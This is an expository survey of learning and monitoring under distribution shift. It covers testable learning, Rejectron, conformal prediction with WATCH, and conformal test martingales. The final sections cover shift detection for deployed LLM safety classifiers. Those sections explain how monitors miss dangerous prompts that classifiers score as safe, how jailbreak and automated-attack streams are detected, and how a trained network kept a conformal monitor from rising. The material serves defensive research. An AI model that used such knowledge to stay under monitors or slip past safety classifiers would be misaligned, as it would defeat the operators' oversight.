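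The test works because the average of (*v*·*x*)^*k* is a combination of moments of order *k*. Matching the moments therefore fixes this average for every direction *v* at once, including the unknown one. For even *k*, the share of inputs with *v*·*x* above τ can't exceed this average divided by τ^*k*. With τ = 4 and an exact match:

| Order of moment *k* | Average of (*v*·*x*)^*k* | Largest possible share of inputs above 4 |
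|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.37% |
| 8 | 105 | 0.16% |

A learner that matches moments up to order 6 can therefore answer −1 every time and be wrong on at most 0.37% of deployment inputs, without seeing any deployment labels.

Moment matching also works for more complicated rules, such as decision trees, and when no rule fits the labels perfectly. The learner fits a polynomial *p* to the training labels and uses its sign as the predictor. The proof requires every rule *f* in the family to lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average stays almost the same in deployment when the moments match. This keeps *p* close to *f* there too, and the deployment error is at most 32λ + ε.

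### What it costs

The table shows how the resources needed for testable learning of halfspaces grow when the training inputs are normally distributed. The last column is only a rough comparison because it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, some of which are in the exponent.

| Rule and labels | Growth | *d* = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with τ = 0, λ = 0 | (*d*/ε)^1.5 training examples | 32,000 |
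| Any halfspace, λ = 0 | *d*^log(1/ε) examples and steps | 40,000 |
| Any halfspace, any λ | *d*^(1/ε²) steps | 10^200 |

The general method is impractical at this accuracy if labels can be imperfect, though Klivans and colleagues have a fast algorithm for halfspaces with τ = 0 that works with imperfect labels. Some families of functions are hard to learn testably even with perfect labels. For example, monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises, take at least 2^(0.04*d*) examples once *d* is large, which is about a trillion for *d* = 1,000. In ordinary learning, without a shift, the exponent grows only with about the square root of *d*.

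*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach from yes-or-no labels to numerical predictions, including those of simple classes of neural networks. When the training inputs are bounded, its algorithms run as fast as the best known ones for learning without a shift. These networks are much simpler than the image and language models in use, and the guarantees depend on assumptions about the training distribution that real photographs or text may not satisfy.

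### Refusing single inputs

Refusing a whole distribution is drastic when only some of the inputs are strange. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the learner refuse individual inputs, which is called selective classification. Suppose the correct rule is "positive inside some interval", and the training data contain positives from 3 to 7 and negatives below 2 and above 8. The interval must then start between 2 and 3 and end between 7 and 8. The learner can refuse inputs in those two gaps and classify everything else without error.

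Their algorithm, Rejectron, finds such gaps for other families of rules:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier *h* on the labelled data.
2. It searches for another rule that agrees with *h* on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs.
3. It refuses every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no further rule of this kind.

The guarantee limits the sum of two rates to ε: the share of inputs from the training distribution that the learner refuses, and the share of deployment inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. It sets no fixed limit on refusals in deployment, because all the inputs there might be unlike the training data.

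Rejectron also needs a batch of deployment inputs. A spammer who finds one image that the classifier gets wrong can send it a thousand times. Each copy looks as normal as the first, so a detector that scores images one at a time accepts them all, but in a batch the copies form a suspicious cluster. This protection requires more training data. With *n* examples and a family of VC dimension *D*, the error falls roughly as √(*D*/*n*) instead of the usual *D*/*n*. For intervals (*D* = 2) and 20,000 examples, that is about 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better when the distributions differ.

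An operator's choice between selective classification and testable learning depends on the fallback for refused inputs. If a tenth of a hospital's scans come from a new machine, a selective classifier can send those scans to a radiologist and keep processing the rest, whereas a testable learner may refuse every scan, including those from the old machines.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing a whole distribution is computationally equivalent to refusing single inputs if nothing is assumed about the training distribution, even though the first task looks easier. If a learner accepts batches of *m* training inputs but often refuses batches of *m* deployment inputs, then replacing the training inputs in a batch with deployment inputs one by one lowers the probability of acceptance overall.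 At least one of the *m* replacements must account for 1/*m* or more of the fall, and that replacement provides a very weak test for single inputs. The proof combines many such tests to divide the input space into regions, and the resulting learner refuses inputs in regions that contain deployment inputs but hardly any training inputs.

Because of the equivalence, known hardness results also apply to testable learning. Without assumptions about the training distribution, learning even halfspaces in this way is at least as hard as a problem that no one has solved efficiently despite decades of work. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the deployment data. For that setting, Klivans, Patel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that can refuse individual inputs.

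### Identical inputs, opposite labels

Rejectron's guarantee requires the correct labelling rule to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, where a change in the law can change the correct label of an image that looks the same. Such a change in the relation between input and correct output is called concept shift. No test on unlabelled data can detect it, as can be shown by a short argument adapted from a proof by Klivans and colleagues.

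Let *f* be the rule that labels the training data, and suppose that the family also contains its opposite, −*f*. Compare two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs and labels | distribution *P*, labelled by *f* | distribution *P*, labelled by *f* |
| Deployment inputs | distribution *P* | distribution *P* |
| Deployment labels, which the learner never sees | *f* | −*f* |

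1. Everything the learner receives has the same distribution in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
2. The input distribution has not changed, so by completeness the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ in both worlds.
3. In World 1, λ is zero, so by soundness the predictor is wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs, except with probability δ.
4. In World 2 every right answer becomes wrong. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner therefore accepts and outputs a predictor that is wrong on at least 1 − ε of the inputs.

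More unlabelled data would not help, because any membership test that uses only inputs accepts equally often in both worlds. Its false acceptance rate in World 2 is therefore 1 minus its false rejection rate in World 1. This is the extreme case of the trade-off that Wan and colleagues proved for monitors, where the readings give no information about whether a state is safe.

The soundness guarantee still holds in World 2 because of λ. Any rule that labels an input correctly in training labels it wrongly in deployment, so its two error rates add up to 1 and λ = 1. The bound of λ + ε is then above 100%, so every predictor satisfies it. The learner has accepted with a valid guarantee that places no limit on its deployment error, and it can't detect this from the data it has seen.

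A complete reversal of labels is unlikely, and Klivans and colleagues call the construction contrived, but the argument also works for small changes. If a new law changes the correct label of 3% of images, and the family contains both the old rule and the new one, then λ = 3%. The learner still accepts the new distribution, and its predictor may be wrong on those 3% as well as on the share ε.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, starts from a standard bound that separates what an operator can measure from what remains hidden:

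deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

The training error can be computed from labelled training data. The discrepancy measures how much more the predictor disagrees with some rule in the family on deployment inputs than on training inputs, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data. But λ can't generally be estimated without deployment labels.

Stavropoulos then removes the training error from the bound by training the predictor *h* differently. For every rule *g* in the family, the share of deployment inputs on which *h* and *g* disagree may exceed *g*'s training error by at most ε. The learner can check this without deployment labels. Now let *g* be the rule that achieves λ. Wherever *h* is wrong in deployment, either *g* is wrong too or *h* and *g* disagree, so

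error of *h* in deployment ≤ error of *g* in deployment + error of *g* in training + ε = λ + ε

World 2 shows that the coefficient of λ can't be smaller than 1, so in this respect the bound is the best possible. Achieving it still takes a lot of computation. For halfspaces and normal training inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad class of algorithms needs time that grows at least as *d*^(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. With the rough figures used above, this lower bound is 10^20 steps, compared with 10^200 for the known method.

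To know λ, an operator therefore needs either outside information, such as news that the law has changed, or some labels from deployment, which could be fed into a sequential test as they arrive. In World 2, a single labelled case would almost certainly reveal the reversal. If only 3% of the labels had changed, the operator would have to label about 100 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed label, and many more to distinguish the change from the predictor's ordinary errors.

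## WATCH: testing whether a conformal guarantee still holds

When labels arrive during deployment, an operator can use them to test whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into prediction sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The paper gives the example of a hospital model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. The hospital may start to admit older patients than the model was built for, or a new microbe may make children more vulnerable.

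### Split conformal prediction

The common version of the method, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled calibration data that the model never trains on. Suppose a model predicts patients' yearly medical costs, and the operator has calibration data for 99 patients and accepts a 10% error rate.

1. For each calibration patient, the operator computes a score that measures how wrong the model was. For numerical predictions this is usually the size of the error, |*y* − *μ*(*x*)|, where *μ*(*x*) is the prediction and *y* the true cost.
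2. The operator sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every cost whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is $2,000 and the model predicts $5,000, the set runs from $3,000 to $7,000.

With *n* calibration scores and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

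The guarantee comes from exchangeability, which means that the order of the 100 patients (the new patient and the other 99) carries no information. If that holds, the new patient's true score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true cost whenever that score is among the 90 smallest, which happens 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, because its large errors make the sets wide.

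The 90% is an average over situations, so coverage can be lower in some of them. If 80% of patients are under 65 and the sets contain the true costs of these younger patients 95% of the time, coverage for older patients could be only 70%, since 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The guarantee also averages over the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn. With 99 scores, long-run coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

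### Correcting for a change in the inputs

Suppose that the model moves to a district where 40% of patients are over 65, compared with 20% in the calibration data. The patients are no longer exchangeable. If costs still depend on a patient's record in the same way, this is a covariate shift, and weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. The method gives each patient a weight:

*w*(*x*) = density of *x* in deployment / density of *x* in the calibration data

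Each older calibration patient now has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each younger one has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The threshold becomes the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, including the new patient's own weight. The new patient's score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large.

This precaution makes the method useless where there are no calibration data. If the new patient's own weight is more than 10% of the total, the other patients' weights cannot add up to 90%. The threshold is then infinite and the prediction set contains every possible cost. The guarantee still holds because the set always includes the true cost, but a doctor learns nothing from it.

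The weights of 99 calibration patients add up to about 99 on average, so the new patient's share is roughly *w*/(99 + *w*). This exceeds 10% when *w* is above 11, so a patient of a kind more than 11 times as common in deployment as in calibration gets an empty answer. With 999 calibration patients the limit rises to 111, but if the calibration population has no such patients, the ratio is infinite and more data from that population won't help.

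In practice the operator has to estimate the ratio, often by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 0.8 probability of coming from deployment, that input gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Wrong weights invalidate the guarantee, but Prinster and colleagues observe that few researchers had tested whether estimated weights were accurate enough.

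### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal p-value measures how strange a new score is compared with earlier ones. With *n* earlier scores *v*ᵢ and a new score *v*, it is

*p* = (number of *v*ᵢ above *v* + *u* × number of scores equal to *v*, including itself) / (*n* + 1)

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. With 99 earlier scores, a new score larger than all of them has a p-value below 0.01. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If each new score also joins the pool before the next one arrives, the p-values are independent of one another.

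A conformal test martingale combines the p-values into a running total, which can be thought of as a bettor's capital. The bettor starts with 1 and, before each p-value appears, chooses a function *f* whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The capital is then multiplied by *f*(*p*). As long as the data are exchangeable, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value.) Large capital is therefore evidence against exchangeability.

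For example, the betting function *f*(*p*) = 0.5/√*p* increases the capital when p-values are small. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the capital unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so three in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by luck:

P(the capital ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*

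To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching *c*, which happens with probability *P*. The game is fair, so the expected capital is still at most 1. Reaching *c* contributes at least *c* × *P* to that expectation, so *c* × *P* can't exceed 1. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The capital of 125 is above that threshold. Running a separate test with a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 100 days would instead give at least one false alarm 63% of the time, if the tests were independent.

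*Retrain or not retrain*, a 2021 chapter by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, proposed using such martingales to decide when a deployed model needs retraining. The score can be any number computed from the data, including the output of a safety classifier that screens requests to a language model.

### How WATCH adapts and when it raises an alarm

An ordinary conformal martingale tests exchangeability, which is a stricter condition than the operator needs. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose sepsis risk is low and easy to predict, the martingale will raise an alarm even though the predictions have become more reliable. WATCH tests the weaker assumption that any change in the data is a covariate shift that the current weights correct.

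WATCH runs two martingales in parallel. The input martingale uses only the patients' records and scores each one by its distance from the most similar earlier record. The main martingale uses the model's prediction errors, so it needs the true labels.

1. At first the main martingale gives all data equal weight, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
2. When the input martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH starts training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and updates it with each observation.
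3. The classifier supplies weights for both the prediction sets and the main martingale's p-values.
4. If the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bettor gains nothing. If the main martingale still passes its threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

Badly estimated weights can trigger the alarm because they leave the p-values unevenly distributed. In one simulation, no straight boundary could separate the old inputs from the new ones. WATCH estimated the weights badly and raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries, but it adapted without raising an alarm when it used a small neural network. Whether WATCH treats a shift as harmful therefore depends partly on the operator's choice of classifier.

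Missing calibration data would not trigger an alarm in the same way, since a prediction set containing every label is always right. WATCH therefore adds a penalty by leaving a new patient's own weight out of the p-value when that weight reaches the error rate. If the weight is 30%, p-values that would have averaged 0.5 average 0.35 instead, so a bettor on small p-values profits.

The combination of the two martingales suggests a cause:

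| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

This diagnosis can be wrong when two things change at once. If a new microbe arrives in the same month as an influx of young patients, both martingales will rise, and WATCH will attribute this to the patients' ages. Retraining on recent labelled data might fix either problem, but if the hospital responded by collecting more records of young patients from before the microbe arrived, it would not fix the problem caused by the microbe.

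### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets: a US medical expenditure survey (33,005 records), measurements of superconductors (21,263) and bicycle rentals (17,379). They also tested it on two sets of digitally corrupted images, MNIST-C (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10-C (small photographs). Neural networks made the predictions.

The medical survey experiment created a mild shift by sampling younger and better-educated people more often after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. Ordinary conformal prediction then covered the true value more often than its 90% target, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals, kept coverage at the target and did not raise an alarm.

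For concept shifts, they changed the labels depending on some of the inputs and counted how many cases passed before the alarm. The comparison includes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the prediction sets miss the true label. All three methods in the table target a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, and the figures are averages over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses |
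|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales raised an alarm at least three times as fast as tracking misses did, probably in part because a p-value reflects how large an error was, while a miss is only a yes or no. WATCH was no faster than the ordinary martingale, but it raises fewer unnecessary alarms.

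The gap narrows under a looser standard that allows one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, while tracking misses after every case needed 111, 154 and 193. But WATCH ran much faster, taking 0.7 seconds on the medical data, compared with 82 seconds for the other method.

On the corrupted digits, WATCH averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms against 25.4 for the ordinary martingale, but it missed slightly more real shifts (2.9 against 2.4). On the most heavily corrupted photographs, it missed fewer (0.9 against 1.2) and had a shorter average delay (130 images against 170). Adapting seems to make WATCH slightly less sensitive to mild shifts but not to severe ones.

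All of these shifts were artificial, and the labels arrived immediately. A hospital that learns outcomes a month late would have to wait that month in addition to the 116 cases. Prinster and colleagues leave trials in real healthcare settings to future work.

### Two gaps in the false-alarm guarantee

The first versions of the paper wrongly claimed in their main theorem that weighted p-values are independent under any kind of shift, as long as the weights are exact. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem in 2026, after a review of the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 revealed the mistake.

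The counterexample uses three coin flips. The first two are fair. If they differ, the third always matches the second, and if they match, the third is also fair. Each p-value taken alone is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. But when the second p-value is below 0.5, the third averages 0.42. A bettor who knows this gains 8.3% on average even though every weight is correct, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

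The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. WATCH tests for covariate shifts that satisfy this condition because the observations are assumed to be independent, so the experimental results remain valid. The condition could fail where each case influences the next, as when an infection spreads through a ward.

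The other gap arises because WATCH, once it starts adapting, saves computation by comparing every new score with the same calibration data. The p-values then share any errors in that sample, and the independence theorem covers only the first p-value. Prinster and colleagues can restore the guarantee by drawing fresh calibration data for every new case, or by assuming that the sample is large enough to match the true distribution. If they rely on that assumption, an alarm may mean only that the calibration sample was too small.

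### When shifted data enter the reference pool

The ordinary martingale avoids this dependence by adding each new score to the pool. After a shift, however, the pool fills with shifted data, and later shifted scores no longer look unusual. Suppose the pool holds 100 scores when a shift occurs, and every later score is higher than all of them. The first p-value is close to 0. Once 100 shifted scores have joined the pool, the average p-value is about 0.25, and after 900 it is 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected without a shift. A shift this large would trigger the alarm long before then, but the evidence of a subtler shift may fade before the capital reaches the threshold.

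Naively comparing every new score with a fixed reference set, the obvious repair, raises false alarms. If the reference scores happen to be slightly high, new scores from the same distribution might have an average p-value of 0.52 instead of 0.5, and a bettor who learns this can keep profiting from it. Errors of this size are typical with 200 reference scores. The best steady bet would multiply the capital by 20 after roughly 1,250 observations, even though the distribution had not changed.

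Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, solve this by taxing each bet. Leaving out a scaling constant, their betting function is

1 + η(*p* − 0.5) − |η|*e*, with *e* = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *p* is the share of the *n* reference scores that are no higher than the new one, and η is the size and direction of the bet. The term *e* is an upper bound on the reference set's error that holds with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 10% and 1,000 reference scores, *e* is 0.039, so the bettor can expect a profit only if the average *p* falls below 0.461 or rises above 0.539. With 100 scores, *e* is 0.122, and the average must fall below 0.378 or rise above 0.622.

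The tax makes the test insensitive when the reference set is small. For normally distributed scores, the average has to move by at least 0.14 standard deviations for the test to detect a shift with 1,000 reference scores, and by 0.44 with 100. On ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, Shaer and colleagues found that their conditional martingale beat the ordinary one with 500 or more reference images.

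The false-alarm guarantee is also weaker than the test's 5% limit suggests. That limit holds for at least 90% of possible reference sets, so the bound over all reference sets is 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%. In experiments, however, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured false-alarm rates below 5% for the conditional martingale on both synthetic scores and photographs.

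They also found that it reacts slowly when a shift comes late. For a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay was 24 observations if the shift came at the start, and 216 if it came after 4,000 normal observations. During the normal observations, the bettor loses wealth on bets that can't win, and has to recover that loss after the shift.

Liu and colleagues repair this by dividing the starting capital among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each holds cash until its turn, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The bettor that starts after 4,000 observations receives only about 2.5 millionths of the capital and must multiply it by eight million to reach a threshold of 20. But capital grows exponentially, so at 25% per observation this takes 72 observations, compared with 14 for a bettor who starts with all the capital.

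On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 reference images and a shift after 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images instead of 245. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the number of clean images before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that any test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay of this order, even if both distributions are known in advance.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the tax by calculating exactly how the repeated comparisons depend on each other. The *n* reference scores divide the number line into *n* + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the next score falls in a given gap is

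(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (*n* + 1 + number of earlier new scores)

With 99 reference scores, the first new score has a 1% chance of landing above them all. If the first ten new scores all land there, the chance for the next rises to 11/110 = 10%, because such high scores are probably more common than they seemed. The bettor profits only by predicting better than this formula, and so gains nothing from errors in the reference set. The false alarm rate, averaged over reference sets, is at most 5%.

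The gain is largest with very little reference data. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10-C photographs, Kuang and Xia counted the images that each test needed to detect 80% of the shifts:

| Reference images | Kuang and Xia's test | Ordinary martingale | Conditional martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

Neither of the two newer papers compares its test with the other's. Kuang and Xia prove a limit on their test's delay that grows with the square root of the quiet period, while Liu and colleagues' limit grows with its logarithm. So an operator who expects late shifts would probably choose Liu and colleagues' test, and one with few reference data would probably choose Kuang and Xia's. Faster tests may be possible, since *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that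 existing procedures of this kind are suboptimal.

### Why silence does not prove that the guarantee holds

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed ones. A test that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly.

The martingales of WATCH and of Shaer and colleagues use bets that gain only when the average p-value moves away from 0.5, so they can miss shifts that leave this average unchanged. Suppose calibration scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and in deployment the standard deviation grows to 1.5 while the mean stays the same. Very high and very low scores both become more common, and their p-values balance, so the average remains 0.5. Kuang and Xia simulated this shift with 1,000 reference scores, and after 1,000 observations the ordinary and conditional martingales had detected it in almost no runs.

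A conformal guarantee would fail badly under the same shift. The 90% threshold on the calibration scores is 1.28. In deployment, 19.6% of scores exceed it, so the sets miss the truth about twice as often as the guarantee allows. A bet on p-values far from 0.5 in either direction detected the shift in nearly every run, but the operator has to choose such a bet beforehand. Kuang and Xia suggest dividing the capital between both kinds of bet, which leaves at least half of what the better bet alone would have produced. Tracking misses directly would also work here because it measures the rate that the guarantee limits, though it was slower in the WATCH experiments.

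A small calibration set imposes a limit that no bet can overcome. Suppose that the scores shift upwards by *m* standard deviations. Kuang and Xia prove that every test which keeps false alarms within α for all distributions detects the shift with a probability of at most

Φ(√*n* × *m* − *z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 1.645 for α = 5%. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and 100 calibration scores, this is 26%, even if monitoring continues for ever. With 1,000 scores it is 94%. An endless stream of deployment data reveals the new distribution exactly, but only the calibration scores carry information about the old one.

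The result also depends on what the monitor observes. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trained a robot's image-processing network to produce features that keep a conformal martingale low. The robot learned a task from demonstrations in which the colours of the table and a bowl changed after each third of the data. The martingale rose sharply after a colour change when it received the raw images or features from ordinary training, but it stayed low when it received the new features. Majumdar wanted the robot to ignore colour so that it would work at tables of other colours. But if colour had mattered to the task, for instance by marking a hot dish, the martingale would have stayed just as low.

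A monitor that receives no labels cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the reversed-labels example for testable learning. Even with labels, a martingale is not expected to rise if the data are perfectly exchangeable and the sets have covered only 70% of older patients since calibration.

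## Safety classifiers: changed traffic and unfiltered traffic

A safety classifier is a program that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. Its operator rarely has the timely labels that WATCH needs, because nobody soon reports which unflagged conversations were dangerous. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests in testing. That figure applies in deployment only if real traffic resembles the test data and the classifier runs on all of it.

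Let *m* be the share of dangerous requests that the classifier reads but misses, and *u* the share that never reaches it. The share that gets through is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*

If *m* and *u* are both 5%, 9.75% of dangerous requests get through. Halving *m* lowers this to 7.4%, and even a perfect classifier would let 5% through. A change in traffic can raise *m*, while an unfiltered route to the model raises *u*.

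### Monitoring the classifier's scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether an operator can detect changed traffic without labels. The monitor uses only the classifier's scores, which estimate how likely each prompt is to be unsafe. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

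*D* = maxₓ |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_reference(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If all the reference scores are below 0.1 and 30 of the latest 100 scores are above 0.1, *D* is at least 0.3. The alarm threshold in one of Leong's set-ups was 0.292, so 30 clearly unusual prompts would trigger the alarm.

Leong simulated streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of one of five other kinds: harmful prompts reworded by a language model, prompts in Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore), long conversations, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and prompts altered by an automated attack. Testing each kind with four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds made 800 runs.

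| Classifier | Parameters | Average delay, by kind of shift | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86 million | 24 to 37 prompts | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 86 million | 25 to 35 prompts | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 28 to 94 prompts | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 28 to 86 prompts | 8.0% |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, it had also raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change. Of the shifts tested, the automated attack took the longest to detect with DeBERTa and the shortest with Llama Guard, so an operator can't assume that delays measured on one classifier apply to another.

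These figures are weak evidence of whether the classifiers became less accurate. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave every new prompt a high score would have triggered the alarm too. Dangerous prompts that receive the same low scores as harmless ones don't change the score distribution, so the monitor is weakest when the classifier misses the most dangerous prompts. When Leong streamed 22 attack prompts, most of which DeBERTa wrongly scored as safe, DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

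Misuse is also likely to be a small part of real traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But when Leong tried CUSUM on more varied harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, a difference that remains unexplained.

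### Why the false-alarm rates are empirical

To set each threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. This method accounts for the overlap between successive windows, but it gives no guarantee for longer streams or other traffic. The threshold also depends mostly on the two or three highest values, so another 50 streams could easily have produced a different one. One of the 50 streams contained the same prompts as the control streams that Leong used to measure false alarms, so that measurement was not fully independent of the threshold.

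The rates in the table are for streams of 500 prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even a 2% rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day if each one behaved like a control stream.

A test martingale, the running bet against exchangeability that WATCH uses, can have a proven limit on false alarms. Leong tried a version that starts a new martingale at every prompt, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1,000 times its starting value. If each is a valid martingale, Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching that threshold to 0.1%, so the chance that any of 50 martingales reaches it is at most 5%. But after 1,000 prompts the monitor has started 1,000 martingales, and their limits add up to 100%, so this calculation no longer gives a useful limit on the chance of a false alarm.

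Leong also did not prove that each one is valid. Every p-value comes from the same 500 reference scores, which creates the dependence that Shaer and colleagues and Kuang and Xia both designed their tests to handle. In 200 harmless streams per classifier, the measured false-alarm rate was between 0% and 1%, but Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores. Leong therefore calls the rates empirical, meaning that they were measured on the tested streams and don't guarantee a limit on false alarms in deployment.

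### Harmless changes that trigger alarms

Even a proved limit would apply only while traffic is exchangeable with the reference data, and ordinary traffic often isn't. For example, successive prompts in a conversation share a subject, students return in September, and a new feature may attract programmers. The order of the prompts then carries information, which violates exchangeability even though nobody is doing anything dangerous.

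Leong measured the effect with 3,768 prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and general conversation, all of which DeBERTa had scored as safe. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Leong had already removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa rated unsafe, but the rest still had unusual scores. For example, creative prompts might score between 0.1 and 0.5 while all others score below 0.1. If creative writing then grows from 10% to 45% of traffic, *D* reaches 0.35 and passes the 0.292 threshold, even if none of the prompts are dangerous.

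Setting the threshold on a representative mix of traffic reduced the false-alarm rate to 2.6%. For slow changes, Leong recommends updating the reference set as traffic arrives, but a slow rise in misuse would then enter the reference set too.

The scores can also change on the same traffic if the operator retrains the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a biology classifier so that far fewer benign requests would trigger it. After an update like this, the operator has to collect new reference scores, because the old ones came from a classifier that is no longer in use.

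### What adaptation restored

After an alarm, Leong's system switches to weighted conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target. For each prompt, it produces a set of labels, which may contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one label, the system uses that label. Otherwise, it abstains.

As in WATCH, a second model supplies the weights. Here it is a logistic regression on the classifier's internal features. With between 768 and 4,096 features and only 300 old prompts to learn from, the regression can separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore scores every old prompt as unlike the new traffic, and each one receives the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights provide almost no correction, and the program reports no error. This happened with three of the four classifiers on all three kinds of shift that Leong tried.

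Compressing the features to 32 dimensions fixed the problem for the two large classifiers on the public jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both. DeBERTa's weights had not collapsed completely. Adaptation raised its coverage by 39 percentage points on the reworded prompts but only 2 on those altered by the automated attack.

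These coverage figures may make adaptation look more useful than it is, because sets containing both labels count as correct. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so it is unclear how many of the recovered cases would go to a human reviewer. The change in traffic was also larger than the covariate shift the weights are designed for, since all the old prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful.

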